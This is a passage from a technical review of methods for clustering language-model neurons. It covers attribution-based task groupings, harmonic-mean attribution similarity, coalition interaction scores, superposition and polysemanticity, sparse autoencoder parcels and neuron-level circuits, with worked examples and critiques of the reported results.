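A period of 2 distinguishes odd sums from even ones, and a period of 5 gives the remainder after division by 5. If sums are spread evenly, these two facts are independent, so neurons that track them have uncorrelated activations. But together they determine the last digit. For example, an even sum with a remainder of 4 must end in 4. Clustering by correlation on arithmetic prompts alone would therefore separate neurons that jointly produce the answer. It might group them on a mixed corpus because they are all inactive on ordinary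 prose, like the two unrelated French neurons in the earlier example.

### Neurons that matter for the same tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) also use attribution in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, but they start from tasks that people have chosen. Their 46 tasks cover four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. These domains correspond to separate networks in the human brain, and the researchers asked whether language models divide them in a similar way.

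Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the gap between the two answers. This estimates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its activation on the other prompt, rather than setting it to zero. A neuron that responds to addition problems in general is equally active on both prompts, so it scores zero even if the model's answer depends on it.

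In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.1% at most, so even tasks in different domains share many more neurons than they would by chance.

They then ablated each task's neurons and tested the model on the other tasks. These are the average drops in accuracy:

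| Neurons ablated | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | below 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The last column is a better control than random neurons, because each set has the same size and is known to matter for some task. The results are good evidence that neurons important for one task tend to matter for related tasks. However, some of the tasks, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, are very closely related, which probably raises the averages for the same domain.

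GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the finer divisions come from the model's reasoning and not just from differences in vocabulary. GPT-2 is much smaller than the other models, so it may also represent vocabulary less well, but Han and colleagues report that separate controls for prompt similarity support their interpretation.

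Han and colleagues clustered tasks rather than neurons, grouping the tasks by the neurons they shared. The resulting groups came close to matching the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. The study therefore supports the idea that parts of a model specialise, but it doesn't show how the neurons within a domain divide into smaller groups.

### Grouping by causes and effects together

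*ADAG* clusters neurons by both what activates them and how they affect the model's predictions. It first selects influential neurons with a gradient method from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For each neuron on each prompt, it then builds two lists of numbers. The first gives each input token's contribution to the neuron's activation, and the second gives the neuron's contribution to each of the model's top five predictions.

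Let $p$ be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input lists and $q$ that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity on a prompt is the harmonic mean:

$$s=\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

If two neurons have nearly the same inputs ($p=0.9$) but quite different effects ($q=0.1$), the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If they push the predictions in opposite directions, $q$ is zero and so is their similarity. *ADAG* averages $s$ over the prompts on which both neurons are influential, then applies spectral clustering. This directly addresses the mismatch Lange and colleagues found between clusters based on what drives neurons and clusters based on their effects.

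Arora and colleagues tried the method on questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the model answered *Austin* with a probability of 96.5%. They divided the influential neurons into 64 clusters and ablated them one at a time. Most ablations hardly changed the answer, but a few did:

| Cluster ablated | Result |
|---|---|
| Promotes the first token of a capital city | *Texas* becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
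| Links Dallas with Texas | *Austin* falls to 52.7% and *Oklahoma* rises to 22.1% |
| Suppresses southern capitals | *Austin* rises to 98.4% |

The wrong answers are more informative than the size of the effects. Without the capital cluster, the model still identifies the right state, and general damage would be unlikely to make it answer *Texas* so confidently.

Arora and colleagues also compared their clustering with k-means, applied to the same lists joined end to end. With 64 clusters, about 10% of the pairs that k-means put together had opposite effects on every prediction, while almost none did with *ADAG*. The silhouette score was 0.02 for k-means and 0.19 for *ADAG*, but the researchers computed it from the attribution lists that *ADAG* was designed to group well. No method in this comparison used activations alone, so the results don't show whether clustering by attribution works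 better than clustering by activation similarity.

### Neurons that matter more together

Joint effect can also mean something stricter: that neurons achieve together what neither could alone. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2026), in *Hedonic Neurons*, looked for such groups, which they call coalitions, in versions of Llama, Mistral and Pythia that they had fine-tuned for information retrieval. In the main task, the model reads a search query and a passage and returns a score for relevance. If $\ell$ is the score, and a subscript marks the neurons removed, the interaction between neurons $i$ and $j$ is

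$$\Delta_{ij}=\ell-\ell_{-i}-\ell_{-j}+\ell_{-ij}$$

Three simple cases show how it behaves:

| | $\ell$ | $\ell_{-i}$ | $\ell_{-j}$ | $\ell_{-ij}$ | $\Delta_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either neuron is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A positive value means that removing both neurons has less effect than the two separate removals combined, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe it as meaning more. In the first row, for example, removing either neuron alone has an effect of 1, and so does removing both. The formula raises the score of neurons that depend on each other, as intended, but lowers the score of neurons that can replace each other. It would therefore tend to split up a redundant group like the *an* neurons, which Shilov and colleagues count as one of their clearest successes.

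The way they measure $\ell$ has a more basic problem. They apply the model's final scoring weights directly to the output of the layer they are studying. That output is a sum over neurons, so under the printed formula, removing one neuron changes the score by the same amount whether or not another is present, and the interaction is exactly zero for every pair in the layer. The reported values are not zero, so their calculation probably includes a nonlinear step that the formula omits, such as the normalisation that these models apply before the final weights. In that case, the interactions come from that step and may not reflect cooperation between the neurons.

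A second version of the method avoids the problem because it doesn't use $\ell$. It scores a pair by

$$\bigl(1-|\cos(v_i,v_j)|\bigr)\,r_{ij}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation of their activations and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their output vectors. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.9 and identical output vectors score 0, while two with a correlation of 0.4 and perpendicular output vectors score 0.4. The measure looks for neurons that respond together but write different things, so it leaves out duplicates.

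Both versions build coalitions the same way. The algorithm samples hundreds of thousands of small random sets of neurons. For each neuron, it finds the set in which that neuron has the highest average score with its three best partners, and links the neuron to those partners. It then extracts groups whose neurons link only to one another and repeats the process with the remaining neurons.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested coalitions by restoring the neurons in them to their state before fine-tuning. The table shows how much this lowered ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, in Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, in a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

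| Grouping | Llama, relevance | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| k-means on activations | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Correlation and output vectors | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Interaction | 0.14 | 0.91 |

Group size could contribute to the coalitions' lead over k-means clusters, which complicates what at first looks like the most direct evidence against activation clusters. In the language models, the k-means clusters had 20 to 45 neurons, while the coalitions ranged from pairs to groups of more than 150. The random groups matched the coalitions in size, so size doesn't explain why the coalitions beat them.

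A drop of 0.14 is also surprisingly large. Fine-tuning raised Llama's ranking quality from 0.18 to 0.75, so one coalition would account for a quarter of the gain, even though each layer has about 500. The figure may apply to the most important coalitions rather than typical ones.

The digit experiment uses groups of about eight units for every method, and the methods rank in the same order. The most common digit made up 88% of the images that most activated a coalition in the trained network, against 20% in a network with random weights. But the units in this experiment are entries of the vector that passes between blocks, not the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer.

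The fourth row of the table is the most interesting for clustering by activation similarity. Its similarity measure adds only the output vectors to ordinary correlation, and the resulting groups do about three times as much damage as k-means groups in Llama. However, this method also replaces k-means with the coalition algorithm. Running the coalition algorithm on plain correlations, with groups of the same size, would show how much of the improvement comes from the output vectors.

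## Neurons that belong to several groups

For some sets of neurons, no partition is right, however much text the researcher records, because at least one neuron belongs in two clusters. Let $F$ be 1 on French text and 0 elsewhere, and let $G$ be 1 on legal text and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the two patterns are independent and equally common, so they have the same variance, and that three neurons carry them like this:

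$$a_1=F+G,\qquad a_2=F,\qquad a_3=G$$

Neuron 1 has twice the variance of neuron 2 and shares all of neuron 2's variation, so their correlation is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. Neurons 1 and 3 have the same correlation for the same reason. Neurons 2 and 3 are uncorrelated.

A cluster of all three neurons groups 2 with 3, although they have nothing in common. Any partition that separates 2 from 3 cuts at least one of neuron 1's links to them, and both links are real. Average linkage on $1-|r|$ first merges neuron 1 with either neuron 2 or neuron 3, at a distance of 0.29. The remaining neuron is then 0.65 away on average, so a cut at 0.5 leaves it alone. Since the two links are equally strong, tiny sampling differences determine which neuron is merged with neuron 1. Two runs that merge different pairs have an adjusted Rand index of −0.5, which is worse than chance. A stability check would reveal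 this problem, but measuring activations on more text wouldn't fix it.

The links also get weaker as neurons carry more patterns. If a neuron carries $m$ independent patterns of equal variance, its correlation with a neuron that carries one of them alone is $1/\sqrt m$. Two neurons that each carry $m$ patterns and share one have a correlation of $1/m$. With five patterns each, that is 0.2, low enough for most thresholds to discard the link. The average correlation of 0.24 between neurons for the same semantic role, mentioned earlier, is about what we would expect if each neuron carried four patterns and shared one, but noise could also explain the low value.

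### More patterns than neurons

A neuron may have to carry several patterns because the model must represent more patterns than it has neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that a layer represents more patterns than it has dimensions by giving each pattern its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) write in *From superposition to sparse codes* that recent evidence points to superposition in neural networks.

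Two gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, are enough to represent three patterns:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Later layers can detect pattern B by computing $-0.5\,a_1+0.87\,a_2$. The result is 1 when B alone is active and −0.5 when A or C alone is active. If A and B are active together, the detectors for A and B each give 0.5 and the detector for C gives −1, so they still identify the right patterns. If all three are active, the activations cancel and both neurons output zero. The scheme therefore works well only if the patterns rarely occur together.

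Clustering cannot recover these three patterns, because two neurons form at most two clusters. If the patterns are independent and equally common, the two neurons are also uncorrelated, since their shared variation from B cancels that from C. A clustering algorithm would then put them in separate clusters, even though representing B or C takes both neurons.

If a layer has more patterns than neurons, some neurons must correspond to several patterns, as the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. The essay also points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons with activations $F+G$ and $F-G$ carry only two patterns, but each neuron responds to both, and the two neurons are uncorrelated. Polysemanticity therefore doesn't prove that a layer has fewer neurons than patterns, but it is a problem for a partition, which puts each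 neuron in only one group.

### How many meanings a neuron has

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, tried to count the meanings of individual neurons in three current models. Their system uses several language-model agents:

1. Collect the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, from chatbot conversations and web pages.
2. Ask one agent for a broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue.
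3. Ask another agent to break this explanation into single conditions.
4. Convert the conditions into vectors and cluster them. Each cluster counts as one meaning.
5. Rewrite the explanation of each meaning over several rounds, so that it predicts the neuron's activations better.

In the four layers tested in each model, neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The average in Llama falls from 5.5 in layer 10 to 4.5 in layer 31, so the counts don't support the paper's description of neurons as more polysemantic in deeper layers.

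These counts depend heavily on the procedure, because step 4 clusters descriptions rather than activations and step 2 encourages long lists of cues. The explanations of Llama's neurons also predicted activations less accurately (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52) than those for the other two models (0.55 to 0.66). Llama's neurons may have more meanings, or they may just be harder to describe.

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) reaches a very different conclusion. Cammarata is a researcher at Goodfire, the interpretability company behind Shilov and colleagues' study. In excerpts quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model.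 Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

With 500 neurons, the sampling error on 70% is only about two percentage points. Deciding what counts as one meaning is a larger source of uncertainty. thezvi warns that the figures behind the rise in interpretable neurons are not directly comparable.

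Cammarata explains neurons that look polysemantic by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another mostly fired on "pr" but also on apparently random strings in web addresses, which turned out to be encoded words containing "pr". His best-known case is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers had long cited as an arbitrary mixture. He now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

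Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary.

Much of the gap between the five meanings in *NeuronScope* and the one in Cammarata's audit comes from how finely each divides meanings. *NeuronScope* could treat "DIY" and "do it yourself" as separate conditions, but they belong to one job in the audit. The two also examine different models, and Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons.

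Clustering depends less on whether two meanings are related than on whether they occur in the same places. The "iy" neuron might correlate with neurons for letter patterns and with neurons for home repairs, but those two sets need not correlate with each other. This is the same problem as with neurons 1, 2 and 3, even though the meanings have a common origin. A partition could therefore fail even if Cammarata is right about how neurons develop.

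The effect of offshoots on clustering depends on their size, however. If the main pattern accounts for 90% of a neuron's variance and an independent offshoot for 10%, the neuron's correlation is 0.95 with a pure neuron for the main pattern and 0.32 with one for the offshoot. Any reasonable algorithm will then group the neuron with the main pattern every time, and the partition will omit only its weak link to the offshoot. For clustering, these shares of variance would be more useful to report than the number of meanings.

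The audit also counts poles, apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. A gated neuron that is strongly positive on French and strongly negative on code could count as two clean poles with one function each, but a correlation treats both poles as one row. Clustering two rows per neuron, $\max(a,0)$ and $\max(-a,0)$, fixes this. It also means that the arbitrary sign of a gated neuron no longer matters, since flipping it only swaps the two rows.

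### Clustering sparse autoencoder features

One response to polysemantic neurons is to cluster sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. In the three-neuron example, a successful sparse autoencoder would learn two features, $F$ with the direction $(1,1,0)$ and $G$ with the direction $(1,0,1)$. The features are uncorrelated, so an algorithm can put them in separate clusters without ignoring a real correlation. Neuron 1 contributes to both features because it has a nonzero entry in both directions. A partition of features can therefore produce overlapping groups of neurons.

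Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to whole models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They run a wide range of task datasets through the model, record how its sparse autoencoder features respond, and cluster features with similar responses across tasks. The resulting groups, which they call parcels after the regions on a brain map, can span many layers. One parcel, labelled "Contradiction Analysis", has active features in layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15.

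They tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which had the highest combined score for clustering quality, description quality and lack of repetition. Since 270 is close to the largest number tried, it is weak evidence that the model naturally divides into about 270 parts.

The similarity between texts that strongly activate the same parcel averaged 0.638, against 0.433 for texts from different parcels. The test statistic, 36,585, is the highest possible for 270 parcels, which implies that similarity was higher within the parcel in all 270 cases. Some of this gap results from the method, because features that respond to the same tasks tend to have similar top texts.

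A prediction test is more informative. Sun and colleagues wrote a description of each parcel's function and used it to predict which held-out examples would activate the parcel most. These predictions were more accurate than those from random clusters, from neurons and from keywords alone (corrected p ≤ 0.001 for each comparison). The advantage over neurons is the best evidence here for using features. But the test only covers when a parcel is active, so it doesn't show what the parcel does.

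They also intervened on the parcels, using 100 examples for each, and report that outputs shifted in the directions the parcels' labels predicted. In another experiment, suppressing the parcels most strongly linked to a capability lowered the log probability of the correct answer more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. The difference was statistically significant, but the linked parcels were also more active than the unrelated ones, so the comparison needs unrelated parcels matched for activity.

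Matched parcels in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B had more similar activation patterns than random baselines. This is good evidence that the parcels recur across models but weaker evidence that they serve a function, since similar training data could produce similar parcels.

Clustering features has problems besides the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. A larger autoencoder can split one pattern into several features, so the number of features in a cluster depends partly on the autoencoder's size. A specific feature can also activate in place of a general one, which is called absorption. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because a separate "snake" feature already covers it. The two features are then never active together on that word, so a co-activation measure will miss the relationship between them.

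A feature can also belong to several groups. A feature for French contracts fits equally well in a group of French features or a group of legal ones, but a partition assigns each feature to only one group. Using features instead of neurons may reduce the number of such cases, but it doesn't remove this constraint.

### Keeping neurons as the units

The other response is that neurons are better units than their reputation suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues compared neurons directly with sparse autoencoder features by looking for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. The task here was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, in four kinds of sentence, such as those that begin "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they used 300 pairs of examples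 to find the circuit and 40 to test it.

They measured how much higher the model scored the right form of the verb than the wrong one. Let $m$ be this gap, with $m(M)$ for the intact model, $m(C)$ when the researchers keep only the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ when they ablate every component under test. Ablated components take their mean values. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

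If the gap is 5 in the intact model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.6 with only the circuit kept, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. The second measure, completeness, replaces $m(C)$ with the gap after ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If that gap is 1.4, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.1. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so faithfulness roughly corresponds to sufficiency and completeness to necessity.

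About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from features. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. The researchers also let the feature circuits include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a unit, so the comparison didn't penalise features for what they failed to capture.

Two changes account for most of the difference from earlier work, in which neurons looked much worse. One was the choice of neurons. Earlier comparisons used the entries of a feed-forward layer's output, the same entries that the brain-imaging study of GPT-2 called neurons. Using the hidden neurons instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues think this is because the nonlinearity acts separately on each hidden neuron, but not on each output entry, which makes patterns more likely to align with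 individual hidden neurons.

The remaining improvement came from RelP, a better way of scoring neurons. Like activation times gradient, it needs only one backward pass, but it treats some nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when computing the gradient. It also corrects for double counting in gated neurons. If an activation is a product $gu$, scoring each factor by its value times its gradient gives $gu$ to both, for a total of $2gu$. RelP halves the gradient so that the scores add up to $gu$.

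Subject–verb agreement is a simple task, so finding a circuit of 200 neurons for it doesn't mean that every behaviour has a circuit that small. An additional test on two Gemma models supported the same conclusion, but it used the same kind of task. Neurons in a small circuit can also have more than one meaning. Neuron 1 in the example could belong to a small circuit for French and to another for legal text. Finding a separate circuit for each task therefore lets groups overlap.

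A second Goodfire study, *Neurons as an interpretable basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), extends the case for analysing neurons to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much newer mixture-of-experts model. Shilov and colleagues summarise it as evidence that a few neurons do much of the computation, and that short descriptions can predict when a neuron fires strongly. However, the other patterns a neuron responds to are most likely to appear in its weak activations.

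Defenders of features can reply that understanding neurons one at a time isn't enough. Nanda worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that takes on a new meaning when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Pattern B in the superposition example is also such a combination. Even an accurate description of each neuron as a mixture of A, B and C would leave out which combination of activations means B.

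The evidence so far favours neurons for narrow, frequent behaviours such as agreement, where ablation tests give clear results without the complication of autoencoder error. Features describe broad functions better, at least on Sun and colleagues' prediction test. The most important comparison for clustering would group neurons and features from the same layer on the same texts, match the groups for size and activity, and run the same causal tests on both, but neither side has done this.

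### What overlapping clusters would solve

A researcher can also keep neurons and drop the partition. Shilov and colleagues suggest overlapping communities as an extension of their method. One approach is to cluster the links instead of the neurons. The link between neurons 1 and 2 goes into one group and the link between 1 and 3 into another, so neuron 1 belongs to both. Another approach, which independent component analysis also takes, gives every neuron a weight for each pattern:

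$$\begin{pmatrix}a_1\\a_2\\a_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}F\\G\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of the matrix give the groups {1, 2} and {1, 3}. This grouping keeps every real link without putting neurons 2 and 3 in the same group.

Correlations alone, however, are not enough to find these weights. Define two other patterns, $P=(F+G)/\sqrt2$ and $Q=(F-G)/\sqrt2$, which are also uncorrelated and equal in variance. Then

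$$a_1=\sqrt2\,P,\qquad a_2=\frac{P+Q}{\sqrt2},\qquad a_3=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt2}$$

These weights give exactly the same correlations, but now neuron 1 has a single pattern and neurons 2 and 3 are mixtures. Correlation alone therefore can't determine which neuron is polysemantic. Requiring the patterns to be independent rules out $P$ and $Q$ here, because they are uncorrelated but $Q$ is always 0 when $P$ is at its highest value. Requiring all weights to be positive would also rule them out, but that makes little sense for gated neurons, whose signs are arbitrary.

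Allowing groups to overlap produces many more candidate groups, as pooling several resolutions does. A partition of 14,336 neurons into groups of at least two has at most 7,168 groups, while the same neurons form about 103 million possible pairs. The researcher also has to choose the minimum weight that makes a neuron a member of a group, and the clustering still doesn't use the neurons' output vectors.

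Overlap also makes groups harder to test. If a researcher ablates {1, 2} as the French group, the ablation also removes neuron 1's response to legal text. On an English contract, it removes an activation of 1 from neuron 1 and leaves neuron 3 untouched. The model may then get worse at contracts, which would make the group look less specific to French than it is. Testing on French text that isn't legal avoids this problem, because neuron 1's activation then comes only from $F$. On a French contract, neuron 1's activation is 2, and removing only the French part means lowering it to 1 instead of 0. This requires knowing how much of the activation comes from each pattern, which the researcher can get from a set of weights like those above or a sparse autoencoder.
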